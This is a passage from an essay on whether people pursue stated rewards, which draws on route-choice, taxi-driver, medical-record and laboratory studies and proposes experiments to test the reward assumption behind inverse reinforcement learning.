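If drivers made only softmax errors, they would still take the fastest route most often over many mornings, so a lasting preference for a slower one counts against claims B and C together. Lima and colleagues' result is weaker evidence than that, because they defined the best route as the one the service suggested from its own estimates of typical traffic, and some drivers may have known a faster one.

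If the favourite route really is slower, habit is an obvious explanation, but a habit could form in more than one way. A driver might fail to learn that the motorway is faster because they happened to try Market Street first, found it good enough and never tested the motorway. Another driver might know that the motorway is faster but like being able to drive to work without thinking. That driver is avoiding the effort of thinking, which the researcher left out of the reward.

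Kim and colleagues model drivers as minimising perceived travel time. One of their examples, from Seoul, shows how hard it is to tell whether drivers misperceive travel times or dislike something about a route that isn't in the model. Two drivers made the same journey at 11 in the morning, when the fastest route took 11.5 minutes. One chose a route that took 13.6 minutes and the other chose one that took 12.6. The fitted model explains the first driver's choice with perceived times of 25.9 minutes for the fastest route and 17.7 for the chosen one.

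The model also assumes that drivers know the current travel times, as they would from a navigation service. Someone who knows that a route takes 11.5 minutes doesn't believe it takes 25.9, so the difference is easier to understand as a dislike of something on that route, such as awkward turns. It can't be a dislike of tolls, because the area has none.

### Walking out one way and back another

By studying walkers, researchers can test a broad class of rewards without knowing what people value. A route's total reward is the sum of the rewards of its streets, so if each street has the same reward in both directions, the route has the same total out and back. The maximum-entropy model then gives each route the same probability in both directions. Someone who takes three routes to a shop on 60%, 30% and 10% of trips should take them home in the same proportions.

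This prediction holds for any β and for any mixture of distance, trees and shop windows in the reward. If people consistently walk out one way and back another, the model cannot explain it with any such reward.

Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, ran such a test on a year of phone data from 14,380 pedestrians in Boston and San Francisco. They chose pairs of points between 200 and 250 metres apart, with at least 50 recorded walks between them and at least 20 in each direction. The test failed for 32% of pairs in Boston and 24% in San Francisco. If people chose routes the same way in both directions, about 5% would fail by chance.

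Habit could produce this asymmetry within one person's walks, since a walker might settle on one route out and another back by accident, then repeat both for months. The researchers therefore pooled the walks of different people, whose accidental habits should tend to cancel out, and still found an asymmetry. This suggests a shared cause, although a few frequent walkers could dominate the data for some pairs. The pairs also included sections of longer walks, so one walk could count several times.

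Bongiorno and colleagues propose that people prefer streets that point towards their destination. Their model gives each street a penalty equal to its length multiplied by the angle between the street and a straight line to the destination, with some random error. If a destination is three blocks east and one block north, and each block is 100 metres long, every direct route is 400 metres. When the angle is measured at the start of each block, going north first has a total penalty of 125, and going all the way east first has a total penalty of 157. The two routes swap penalties on the way home, so a person following this rule returns by the other route and walks in a loop.

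Several other explanations also escape the test:

- **Costs that depend on direction.** *Where Do People Prefer to Walk?*, a study of pedestrian GPS records, found that only very steep streets put people off, and then only uphill. A walker may sensibly take a gentle route up and a steep one down.
- **Costs that depend on the time.** A street may be sunny in the morning and crowded in the evening.
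- **Discounting.** If later rewards count for less, the order of the streets matters, so the same route can have different totals out and back.
- **A different softmax rule.** Applying the rule at each junction can give different probabilities on the return trip, as Ziebart and colleagues noticed in their work on route models.

Distance is the same in both directions, so if either of the first two explanations is right, walkers care about something besides distance, which contradicts claim B if distance is the given reward. If the last is right, they could care only about distance but make errors of another kind. Bongiorno and colleagues did not measure slope, sunlight or crowds, so their test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

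They favour the idea that direction is a mental shortcut. Their direction model explained 68% of walks better than a noisy distance model did when the endpoints were 150 metres apart, but only 53% at one kilometre. They suggest that people rely on the shortcut for short walks and take more care over distance when a mistake would add more effort. If so, people may want a short walk but plan it imperfectly.

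Other researchers have treated detours in similar data from Boston as evidence of what people value, rather than as planning errors. Salazar Miranda, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Desirable streets*, used departures from the shortest path to score how desirable each street is. Basu and Sevtsuk (2022), in *City-wide pedestrian route choice analysis using big data from Boston and San Francisco*, used 11,165 walks to estimate how much further people will walk for particular street features.

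The choice of walks also affects this comparison. Bongiorno and colleagues excluded walks more than 80% longer than the shortest route, to remove sightseeing, exercise and trips with several purposes. This makes sense for studying how people plan, but it also removes many of the walks on which people most clearly wanted something other than a short route.

### Do taxi drivers stop at a daily target?

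Taxi drivers seem closer to players with a score, because each fare adds a known amount to their income. Many can also choose when to stop working. A driver who wants the most money for a given number of hours should work longer on days when fares are plentiful and go home early when they are scarce.

In 1997, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported that New York cab drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour, as if they had a daily income target. A driver aiming for $200 a day would work ten hours at $20 an hour and eight hours at $25 an hour, earning $400 for 18 hours' work over the two days. Moving two hours from the bad day to the good one would bring in $410 for the same total hours.

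Economists measure how working hours respond to pay using the wage elasticity of hours, the percentage change in hours worked when hourly earnings rise by 1%. It is −1 for a driver who always stops at the same income and positive for one who works longer on days when hourly earnings are higher. But errors in recorded hours can make it look negative. If a driver earns $200 in ten hours but the record shows only eight, the driver appears to have earned $25 an hour instead of $20 and to have stopped early. Camerer and colleagues tried to correct for this by using other drivers' earnings on the same day.

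Henry Farber instead studied whether drivers stopped after each fare. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, he argued that one day's earnings make little difference to a person's wealth, so the hours already worked should affect the decision to stop much more than the money already earned. His results fitted this prediction. In the later *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply* (2008), he used a model in which each driver could have an income target. The estimated targets varied a lot from day to day, and most shifts ended before the driver reached them.

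Crawford and Meng showed in 2011 that Farber's data could still fit a theory of targets if drivers had targets for both hours and income, based on what they expected that day. When fares are unusually good, a driver reaches the income target first but may keep working until they reach the hours target. This theory explains more of the data but is harder to refute, because the researcher has to estimate what drivers expected.

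*Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (Farber, 2014) later used much better data, the complete record of New York taxi trips from 2009 to 2013. Drivers generally worked more when they could earn more, whether or not they could have anticipated the change. Elasticities varied considerably between drivers but were rarely substantially negative. New drivers with smaller elasticities were more likely to quit, while those who stayed soon learned to work more on better days.

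This made strict daily targets look uncommon, but it did not show that earlier earnings have no effect. Thakral and Tô (2021), in *Daily Labor Supply and Adaptive Reference Points*, examined when during a shift drivers earned their money. Drivers were more likely to stop after earning more, but recent earnings had a much stronger effect than earlier ones. A fixed daily target can't explain this difference, since a dollar earned in the morning counts towards it as much as a dollar earned in the last hour.

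Thakral and Tô propose that drivers have an earnings target that adjusts with a delay. Suppose a driver expects to make $200 in a shift and gets an extra $50. If the extra $50 comes early in the shift, the target has time to rise towards $250 and the driver works a normal shift. If it comes near the end, the target is still close to $200, so the driver reaches it early and is more likely to go home. This helps explain why some studies found signs of targets while others found drivers responding sensibly to higher pay.

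The debate has continued beyond New York. *Taxi Drivers' Response to Cancellations and No-Shows* studies drivers in Singapore who lose income by chance when passengers cancel a booking or fail to appear. These losses are useful because they are largely unrelated to how easy it is to find passengers that day. The results support income targets, including in how drivers at different income levels respond.

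Even clear evidence of an income target would not show which part of the model is wrong. A driver might dislike falling short of an expected income, in which case the given reward leaves out one of the driver's aims. Another might use the target as a rule of thumb because it is hard to predict how good the next hour will be. Dupas and Robinson suggest a third explanation in *Daily Needs Income Targets and Labor Supply*, a study of 257 bicycle-taxi drivers in western Kenya, many of whom treated the cash they needed that day as a target. The work may be so tiring that drivers are tempted to quit early, and the target may keep them going. If so, the target helps drivers cope with a bias, and a researcher who treated it only as a mistake might recommend dropping a useful rule.

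### Changing goals or better knowledge?

New drivers in New York changed their behaviour as they gained experience. A similar change can look like a change of goals if the researcher fits a new reward each month. In *Dissecting the Learning Curve of Taxi Drivers*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2019) used inverse reinforcement learning to fit monthly rewards to GPS records from taxis in Shenzhen. They described each place and time by ten features, including the number of passengers picked up there, typical trip length, traffic and distance from the driver's home. They then inferred how much weight each driver gave to each feature when looking for passengers.

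The study compared two groups of 200 drivers between July and December 2016. One group's hourly earnings had risen the most, and the other's had hardly changed. The improving drivers' weights on pickups, trip time and traffic changed significantly, but only over periods longer than three months. The other group's weights did not change significantly. One improving driver, whose earnings rose from 41.84 to 52.24 yuan an hour, had started spending the morning rush hour in areas with more passengers.

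This driver probably wanted money all along and learned where to find it, rather than coming to care about pickups for their own sake. Pan and colleagues describe the weights both as preferences and as knowledge. If the researcher instead fixed the reward as earnings, the same change would appear as better beliefs about the city, and that reading is compatible with claim B throughout.

The method assumes that drivers have found a nearly optimal strategy, so Pan and colleagues chose drivers from the 3,000 highest earners in each month. But the drivers whose earnings rose most had evidently not yet found their best strategy in July, so the first set of weights inferred for them may poorly reflect what they wanted then.

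This matters if the researcher wants to predict what drivers will do elsewhere. A driver who moved to a new city would probably still want money but would no longer know where the passengers were. If the researcher carried over the weight on pickups, they would wrongly assume that the driver knew this on the first day.

### When the doctor knows more than the record

The problem of missing facts is especially clear in medical records. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which doctors always give treatment A to patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. A quarter of patients have low blood pressure, but the data don't include blood pressure.

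These doctors never make a mistake, but a researcher who fits an ordinary reward to these data will conclude that B is better and that the doctors choose wrongly a quarter of the time. With β = 1, the inferred advantage of B is log 3, or about 1.1. If the researcher had instead fixed the advantage at 5 to measure how careful the doctors are, the estimate of β would be only 0.22.

Benac and colleagues instead assume that the doctors choose nearly optimally, and ask how little missing information would explain those choices. Their method has two stages.

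1. Fit one reward for all patients, using the recorded information and the causal version of the maximum-entropy model.
2. Keep that reward fixed, and give each patient's stay its own adjustments to the rewards of the treatments. Search for small adjustments that make the doctors' choices look close to optimal.

The method penalises each adjustment once per stay, however many decisions it affects. It also restricts each adjustment to a limited range of recorded conditions, to show where information seems to be missing. The average size of the adjustments measures how much hidden information the doctors would have needed, but does not identify that information.

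The researchers first tested this on simulated tasks where they knew what was missing. The average adjustment was 1.2 when one hidden fact determined whether an agent should go left or right. It was 1.1 when the same fact determined two of these choices, and 2.7 when two separate facts determined them. So the adjustment depended more on how much information was missing than on how many decisions were puzzling.

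They then applied the method to records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure. Each hour, the doctors could give fluids, a drug that raises blood pressure, both or neither.

| Information given to the model | Match without adjustments | Match with adjustments | Average adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time only | 54.8% | 90.2% | 13.66 |
| Time and weakly predictive measurements | 55.2% | 90.7% | 13.56 |
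| Time and all 14 clinical measurements | 63.2% | 89.4% | 5.63 |

Adding useful measurements more than halved the adjustment needed, while adding weak ones made almost no difference. One would expect this if doctors were acting on information the model lacked. The apparent error rate also depends on the record, since the same doctors seem to depart from the fitted reward 45% of the time in one version of the data and 37% in another.

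The rise to about 90% is less informative, because the method fits each stay's adjustments to the same choices they are then used to explain. If one doctor favours fluids out of habit and another favours drugs, the adjustments can account for that difference as easily as for a hidden symptom. They can also account for mistakes. The method assumes that doctors choose well, so it cannot test whether they do. Benac and colleagues offer it as a way to judge how far to trust a dataset, and the assumption is reasonable for that purpose.

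Patients' outcomes might help to separate these explanations. If treatment A was often a mistake, patients who received it should tend to do worse than similar patients who received B. If the doctors were instead responding to an unrecorded symptom, the patients who received A would not necessarily do worse. But that symptom might also make patients more likely to do badly under either treatment, so the comparison could mislead.

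### Failures of the reward, the planning or the record

There is fairly good evidence that commuters' reward includes more than travel time, mainly that drivers keep to favourite routes a navigation service would not choose. This is weaker evidence that they knowingly give up much time for something else, because most lose only a few minutes and the longest detours are the most likely to include an errand missing from the GPS record.

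The best evidence for bad planning comes from taxi drivers, because those who stay in the job move towards the behaviour the given reward predicts. Drivers who wanted something other than money would have less reason to change this way. But drivers who respond less to good days tend to quit, so a study of only experienced drivers would make claim B look more accurate than it is for everyone who tries the job.

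The hardest explanation to rule out is that people act on facts the researcher can't see. This could account for at least part of the departures from the stated reward in all of these tasks. The evidence therefore does not establish that people pursue the given reward in games and abandon it elsewhere, since some of the difference may come from how much the researcher can see. To measure how much, researchers need tasks in which they control both what people know and what they stand to gain.

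## Laboratory designs that could test the assumption

In a laboratory, the experimenter controls what participants know and what they earn. This should make claim B easy to arrange, since paying participants according to a reward gives them a reason to pursue it. Economists have relied on this idea for half a century and have found several ways it can fail.

### How an experimenter gives someone a reward

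Vernon Smith set out the theory of induced value in 1976 and extended it in 1982. An experimenter can't see how much a participant values an imaginary good, but can promise to buy it back for cash. A participant who will get 50p for a token should then treat the token as worth 50p. Smith specified conditions under which this works.

1. **Nonsatiation.** Participants always prefer more of the payment to less.
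2. **Saliency.** The payment depends on what participants do, and they know how.
3. **Dominance.** The payment outweighs anything else they care about in the task, such as boredom or the effort of thinking.
4. **Privacy.** Participants know only their own payments, so they have no reason to feel envy or guilt.

The ultimatum game breaks the privacy condition, because the responder knows the proposer's share. Dominance, which requires the payment to outweigh the effort of choosing well, is the hardest condition to check because the experimenter can't see how much participants dislike the effort. If a better choice earns a participant 1p more but takes thinking that feels like losing 2p, it is sensible for them to choose carelessly.

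When all four conditions hold, claim B is close to true by construction, so a laboratory test of claim B mainly tests whether the experimenter met those conditions.

Some researchers assume claim B without testing it. Xu and Ji (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Measurement Model*, estimate a β for each player of an educational science game and interpret it as ability. They acknowledge that differences in understanding, goals or strategy may be confused with β in the earlier model they build on, which gives everyone the same goal. In their own data, players with a higher β collected more reward and completed more tasks. But a student who wandered around the game for fun would score low on all three measures, so the correlation between them doesn't show that β measures ability.

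### When the payment differs from the score

Experimenters sometimes pay for something other than the score they analyse. *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) compared AI agents with college students on 20 new text games whose rules the players had to discover. Between 21 and 30 students played each game. They earned money for taking part, and the highest scorers received additional rewards.

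Suppose 25 people play a game in which a safe strategy always scores 60, while a risky one scores 90 a fifth of the time and 30 otherwise, for an average of 42. The top scorer wins a prize, and ties are broken at random. If the other 24 play safe, a player has a 4% chance of winning by playing safe and a 20% chance by taking the risk. A researcher who took the score as the reward would treat the risky choice as an error that loses 18 points on average. Players with no hope of the prize also have little financial reason to try.

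The students' results are consistent with this kind of incentive. The best player of each game reached an average peak of 84.3 out of 100 but averaged 53.5 over all attempts. Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, the strongest tested AI agent with a similar peak, peaked at 81.8 and averaged 62.3. Part of the gap between the students' peak and average comes from selecting the players with the highest peaks. In games that stayed the same between attempts, the top three students also repeated their earlier actions less than the agents did. Li and colleagues suggest that people explore more broadly, which may be right, but the bonus also gave the students a reason to explore.

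Paying participants a fixed amount for each point makes the payment match the reward in the researcher's model, though it costs more than awarding a few prizes.

### Explaining the pay and explaining the task

David Danz, Lise Vesterlund and Alistair Wilson showed in 2022 that even a payment that matches the model can mislead people about what to do. They used the binarized scoring rule, a standard way of paying people to state probabilities honestly. If someone reports probability q, their chance of winning a prize is 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. People maximise their chance of winning by reporting the probability they believe.

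The three researchers found that people's reports deviated more from the truth, towards the middle of the scale, when they were told about these incentives. When participants just chose among the sets of prize chances that the rule offers, most did not choose the theoretically best one.

Suppose an event has a 20% probability, and a participant's chance of winning a prize depends on the probability they report. Raising the report from 20% to 30% increases that chance from 36% to 51% if the event happens, and reduces it from 96% to 91% if it doesn't. Gaining 15 points at the risk of losing 5 looks worthwhile, but the loss is four times as likely as the gain, so the overall chance of winning falls from 84% to 83%. A participant who fails to weight the two changes by their probabilities may still want the prize as much as the experimenter intended, and the mistake lowers their chance of winning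 so little that experience would hardly correct it.

Better instructions can have the opposite effect when they explain the task itself. Psychologists use the two-stage task to separate planning from habit. A participant first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second stage, where a further choice may win a reward, but occasionally it leads to the other option's stage. Suppose a participant chooses one option, reaches the other option's stage and wins there. A planner will tend to switch options next time, because the other option leads to that stage more often. Someone who repeats whatever was last rewarded will choose the same option again.

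Earlier studies had found that healthy adults used both planning and habit. In *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task*, Hare and Feher da Silva (2020) gave participants more detailed instructions, and the participants then behaved mainly like planners. The new instructions replaced abstract symbols and probabilities with a story about causes and effects, as the researchers explain in *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*. They also showed in simulations that someone who planned with a mistaken understanding of the task could appear to mix planning and habit.

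Clear instructions don't remove every such effect. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reanalyses data from a later story-based version by Feher da Silva and colleagues, who had told participants that an option's position on the screen did not matter. People were still more likely to choose the same position again after a reward.

For claim B, a researcher should first find out what participants think the task is. Otherwise, the researcher may mistake a misunderstanding for a flaw in planning or an unusual aim. The researcher should also test the wording of the payment rule, since a complete explanation may do more harm than a simple one.

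### Sorting people by how they plan

In some experiments, researchers give people known payoffs and study how they plan. Daniel Houser, Michael Keane and Kevin McCabe published an influential one in 2004. Participants faced a difficult problem in which each choice earned something immediately and affected later opportunities, partly through chance. They practised before playing for money.

Because the researchers knew the immediate payoffs, they only had to infer how people valued the future. They modelled this value as a flexible function of the person's situation, and assumed that the population had a few types, each with its own function and amount of noise. They then estimated how many types there were and which one each person probably belonged to.

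Participants fell into three types, labelled "near rational", "fatalist" and "confused". The near-rational group came close to the best strategy, while the fatalists gave too little weight to how their choices would affect the future. Fitting a single β to everyone would have treated the fatalists' consistent mistake as noise.

The procedure assumes that everyone values the immediate payoffs as the experimenter intends, so it can't test claim B. A bored participant who clicked quickly to get home might be classified as confused. The practice rounds provide some indirect evidence. Types who did well in practice also tended to do well for money, which suggests that many people pursued the stated payoffs before they could earn anything. The match was far from perfect, and the researchers attributed the differences partly to learning, greater effort when money was at stake, and errors in sorting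 people into types.

### Paths that begin with a large loss

*Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) describes a task designed to reveal one planning error. Forty-six people used two buttons to move between six boxes on a screen. Each move won or lost a fixed sum, and participants had to plan sequences of two to eight moves to get the highest total. They could earn up to £20 for performance, plus £10 for their time and travel.

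Before the main task, each person practised until they could reach a target box in nine out of ten attempts. In half of the main rounds, they had to enter their last two to four moves at once, without feedback. These steps make it unlikely that people were guessing or did not know the map.

The largest gain was 140p. The largest loss was 140p for one group, 100p for another and 70p for a third. In the first group, people who avoided the large loss could always find an equally good path. In the other two, avoiding it often cost them money.

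People in all three groups tended to stop thinking about a path once it reached the large loss. A path that loses 70p and then gains 140p is worth 70p. A person who stops at the loss half the time values it at −70 + 0.5 × 140 = 0, and so prefers an alternative worth 20p.

In 77% of choices, a model of someone who looked all the way ahead gave the higher value to the option people chose. The best model, which allowed for people to stop looking ahead at large losses and to be attracted to boxes that had previously led to rewards, did so in 91%. Its estimates implied that 40 of the 46 people were more likely to stop looking ahead after a large loss than after other outcomes. People were no less likely to stop in the groups where stopping meant missing out on a lot of reward.

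Huys and colleagues found some sign that people dislike losses more than they like gains, which a critic of claim B might offer as the whole explanation. Losses weighed about 1.4 times as much as equal gains, but the researchers still needed the tendency to stop thinking to explain the choices. People also accepted a large loss when it came early in a short sequence, but often avoided the same stretch of the map when it came later in a longer one. A fixed dislike of losses would apply equally in both places.

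Another result supports the same conclusion. With one move left in a certain box, people could either gain or lose 20p. About 40% of the time they chose the loss, which led to a box where they had often collected the large reward on earlier rounds. This choice served no obvious aim, so the experiment is good evidence that people can pursue the given reward and still make large, systematic errors, as the second view predicts. As in chess endgames, the size of the loss did not fully determine how often people made an error.

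### Judging behaviour under a known reward

Claim B matters for people's judgements as well as their actions. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) taught people the reward for a delivery game, then asked them to compare pairs of short clips of a van driving around a map. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and each step cost $1 or $2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks.

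Most methods that learn from such comparisons assume that people prefer the clip with the larger sum of rewards. Suppose each step costs $1, and one clip shows two steps towards the destination while the other shows two steps away from it. Both clips sum to −2, so the usual model predicts an even split. The researchers instead propose that people prefer the clip with less regret, which is the total amount by which its steps fall short of the best available. The steps towards the destination have no regret. Each step away costs $1 and adds another $1 to the remaining journey, so the second clip has a regret of 4. With β = 1, the regret model predicts that people prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

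The regret model predicted the answers better, with an average loss of 0.57 against 0.62 for the summed reward and 0.69 for guessing. These losses correspond to giving the typical answer a probability of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret model still left much of the variation in people's answers unexplained, even though the researchers knew the reward.

There are two reasons to be cautious about what the study implies for claim B. Every participant received $5 whatever they answered, so the dollars in the game were imaginary and the study didn't meet Smith's saliency condition. Knox and colleagues also kept only 50 of their 143 participants. They removed 58 for poor answers to a comprehension test, then another 35 who at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep to one in which it didn't. The second rule is reasonable if the goal is clean data for training software, but it removes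 people because their judgements contradict the given reward, which would make claim B look more accurate than it is.

In a follow-up, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) asked whether people could learn to fit the model. They taught everyone the same reward and varied only how participants judged the clips.

| What the researchers changed | People in each group | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
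|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant number beside each clip | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Taught it in one game, tested in another | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changed only the wording of the question | 9 | Small | Too small to be sure |

The small shift came from asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?". Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a new game tired people out. The untrained group was also fairly close to the regret model to begin with, which left less room for improvement.

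Fitting the model better did not always help to recover the reward. People who learned to judge by summed reward fitted the model better, but software that learned from their answers performed comparatively poorly. The researchers attribute this to a weakness of the model. Adding $2 to the reward for every step changes the sums for two equally long clips by the same amount, so the predicted preferences stay the same. But it also turns a cost of $1 per step into a gain of $1, so the best plan becomes to keep taking steps without ever reaching the destination.

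These results show that people can express the same information about a reward differently, depending on the question. They also suggest that researchers could make claim B more accurate by training people until they follow the model. However, the researchers would then be studying trained people, whose habits may not carry over to the next task.

### A proposal: one problem as a game and as a job

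None of these experiments compares a game with a job while keeping everything else the same. The design proposed below is meant to do so, and all of its percentages are predictions.

Each participant guides a van through 200 short rounds. A typical round has two routes, each with three gains or charges that stay hidden until the participant clicks on them. The participant has ten seconds to choose. One route is worth 8p in total and the other 4p. One of the two also takes 20 extra key presses to drive.

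Half of the participants, chosen at random, play a treasure hunt in which the numbers represent gold. The other half do the same task presented as a shift at a delivery firm, with the numbers representing the firm's takings. Both groups see the same numbers and layout and use the same keys. Everyone receives a penny for each unit, and there is no prize for the top score. Because people choose differently when they think they are training an AI, everyone should get the same explanation of the study's purpose.

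Half of the rounds are trap rounds, in which the better route starts with a large loss. A participant who takes it might lose 20p, then gain 10p and 18p, for a net gain of 8p.

The experimenter varies the rounds in four ways:

- doubling every gain and charge;
- swapping the two routes' payments, so that the route with the extra key presses now pays more;
- adding an exact copy of the worse route;
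- removing the pay, so that participants receive a flat fee while the numbers stay on the screen.

There are 40 rounds of each kind and 40 ordinary ones. The paid rounds come in random order, so participants can't settle into a new standard for what counts as a lot of money. The unpaid rounds form a separate block, which comes first for half the participants and last for the others.

### What each view predicts

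Suppose a noisy optimiser picks the better of two routes in 70% of ordinary rounds, or odds of 7 to 3. Under the softmax rule, doubling the difference in value between the routes squares the odds to 49 to 9, so the optimiser would pick the better route about 84.5% of the time.

A biased planner applies the same rule to the values they perceive. In the trap round, suppose they count only five sevenths of the 28p that follows the loss. They then value the better route at −20 + 20 = 0, which is 4p less than the other route, so they choose the better route only 30% of the time. Doubling the payments also doubles this mistaken difference, so they choose the better route even less often, 15.5% of the time.

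A third participant understands the payments but dislikes the key presses. For this person,

log-odds of the easier route = β × (its advantage in pence) + k

where k is the strength of the dislike. If the easier route pays 4p more and the person takes it 70% of the time, the log-odds are 0.85. Suppose money contributes 0.35 of this and the key presses 0.50. The table gives the share of choices that go to the route with the higher total. In the third column, this is the easier route except when the payments have been swapped.

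| Rounds | Noisy optimiser | Biased planner, trap rounds | Dislikes the key presses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 70% | 30% | 70% |
| Payments doubled | 84.5% | 15.5% | 76.8% |
| Payments swapped | 70% | 30% | 46.2% |
| Copy of the worse route added | 53.8% | 17.6% | 53.8% |
| Pay removed | 50% | 50% | 62.2% |

Swapping the payments separates the explanations best. When the large loss moves to the other route, the biased planner's error moves with it, but the third participant still prefers the easier route. The swap also lets the researcher measure k directly, as the average of the log-odds of choosing the easier route before the swap (0.85) and after it (0.15). Half the difference between these two values is the effect of the money.

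Doubling the payments is less decisive on its own. A result of 77% could occur because a participant dislikes the key presses, or because they judge sums partly relative to what they are used to. A participant who concentrates harder when more is at stake could exceed 84.5%.

Copying a route tests claim C in all three columns because each column relies on the softmax rule. If people treat the two copies as one route, their choice percentages should be the same as without the copy.

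The prediction in the last row depends on people wanting the money. If they want a high number on the screen for its own sake, removing the pay should change nothing. That motive seems more likely in the treasure hunt, since people in an earlier experiment opened more squares on grids with higher points even though their pay was fixed. If the game group stayed at 70% while the job group fell to 50%, claim B would be true of the score in the game and of the pay in the job.

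The table has no column for a person with no fixed reward, because this view doesn't predict a particular percentage, only that k will vary. The researcher could test this by inviting participants back a week later to see whether their dislike of the key presses had changed, or by checking whether it depended on the story when the work was the same.

If the assumption holds in games and fails elsewhere, k should be near zero in the treasure hunt and clearly different from zero in the delivery job. A job group that was only more careless would not support the claim, because someone who chose the better route only 60% of the time, both before and after the swap, would have a lower β but the same aim.

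### How many choices and how many people

To compare two percentages, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent choices needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 1.28)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 1.28 gives a 90% chance of detecting a real difference. For 70% and 84.5%, n is 171.

Choices by the same person are correlated, because some people are more careful than others. If each person makes m choices and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, the researcher needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many choices as if all were independent. With 20 choices per person and a ρ of 0.2, this factor is 4.8, so the number of choices needed rises from 171 to about 821, which requires 42 people.

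| Comparison | Percentages | Independent choices per group | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and doubled payments | 70% and 84.5% | 171 | 42 |
| Ordinary and swapped payments | 70% and 46.2% | 85 | 21 |
| With and without the copied route | 70% and 53.8% | 185 | 45 |
| Game and job, both with doubled payments | 84.5% and 76.8% | 545 | 131 |

These figures assume that different people see the two versions. The researcher will usually need fewer people when the same people see both, as in the first three rows. Adding rounds per person helps much less than adding people. With a ρ of 0.2, the first comparison would need about 34 people per group even if each made a thousand choices.

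The experiment is meant to compare the game with the job, and this comparison needs the most people if it relies on doubled payments. With swapped payments, 21 people per group would be enough to distinguish 70% from 46.2%. The dislike of key presses might be weaker than in the example, so a sensible plan is to recruit about 300 people and treat the swap as the main test. A small pilot should come first to estimate ρ. If ρ were 0.5, the last row would need 287 people per group.

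### Checking understanding and effort

Before the paid rounds, the researcher should test whether participants understand the payments by asking them to work out how much they would earn from a sample route. The researcher should not exclude anyone for choosing the worse route, and should report the results both with and without the participants who failed this test.

After a random tenth of the rounds, the experimenter can ask participants which route was worth more. Someone who chose the worse route and wrongly believes it was worth more has made a planning error. Someone who chose it but correctly identifies the better route has either slipped or wanted something else. Slips should not favour the route with fewer key presses, so a bias towards that route would suggest that people wanted to save effort. Asking after only a few rounds reduces the risk that the question makes people more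 careful.

The clicks provide another check. A participant who sees the large loss and doesn't uncover the numbers behind it is probably doing what Huys and colleagues described, while one who uncovers nothing is not trying. Click records need careful interpretation because people can stop looking for several reasons. In one of the text games in *Learn2Play Bench*, the two players with the highest peaks made 17 and 40 test queries in their first or second attempts and almost none by the fourth. Li and colleagues could not tell whether effort, confidence or frustration explained the drop.

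The experimenter should therefore measure separately how much participants dislike the effort. At the end, participants can choose between doing nothing and doing 20 key presses for a stated sum, which varies from 1p to 10p. The computer then picks one of their choices at random and carries it out. The third participant in the table dislikes the key presses about as much as losing 5.8p, so they should refuse 5p and usually accept 7p. The experimenter can then predict the choices in the swapped rounds before looking at them, which guards against adding a new aim to the model to explain each result.

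If the key presses do matter, higher pay can restore Smith's dominance condition. At ten times the original payments, the third participant would choose the better route 95% of the time even when it takes more key presses, compared with 97% for someone who didn't mind them. But people make few errors at those stakes, and researchers need errors to learn about planning. The best calibration task would therefore pay just enough for the key presses to stop mattering much.

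The delivery job would still be a job mainly in name, because it lasts about half an hour and nobody's career or rent depends on it. If the two groups behaved alike, the experiment would show that describing a task as work doesn't change what people pursue, but real employment still might.

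## Field designs that could test the assumption

A field experiment changes one thing about a job people already do or a journey they already make, so their careers, families and rent still affect the decision. The researcher has less control than in a laboratory and needs another way to check whether an inferred reward is the person's own. One way is to fit the model before the change, publish a forecast, and compare it with what people do. If people are pursuing the inferred reward, it should still predict their choices after the change.

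Suppose the driver with the 60/30/10 log, whose fitted weight was −0.61 per minute, gains a fourth route that takes 12 minutes. If the motorway has a weight of 1, the new route's weight is exp(−0.61 × 2), or about 0.30. All four weights sum to 2.00, so the model predicts that the driver will take the new route on 15% of mornings. This should be about right if the driver cares only about travel time, but will probably be wrong if Market Street's share came from the school run.

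Accuracy on past choices can't replace this test. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Auditing and Fixing Economic Validity in Tabular Foundation Models for Discrete Choice* that large pretrained models predict choices accurately but sometimes predict that demand will rise when the price rises. But even a successful forecast can't rule out the possibility that a driver wants traffic and always fails to find it.

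### A new railway in San Francisco

The best-known test of this kind used the opening of BART, the San Francisco Bay Area's rail system, in the early 1970s. McFadden (2002) recalls in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models* that the official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's team surveyed commuters before the opening and forecast 6.3% with a softmax model. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

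That match excludes the option the model predicted least accurately. In *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test of Disaggregate Travel Demand Models*, Train (1977) fitted the model to 771 workers who drove alone, shared a car, or took a bus that they reached on foot or by car. This gave weights for cost, travel time, walking, waiting and other features. Train then used these weights to forecast people's choices once they could also take BART, reaching it on foot, by bus or by car.

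| Way of travelling | Forecast, all options | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual without walkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% | 55.8% | 59.9% |
| Sharing a car | 21.0% | 21.6% | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Bus | 13.6% | 12.1% | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| BART | 12.3% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 6.2% |

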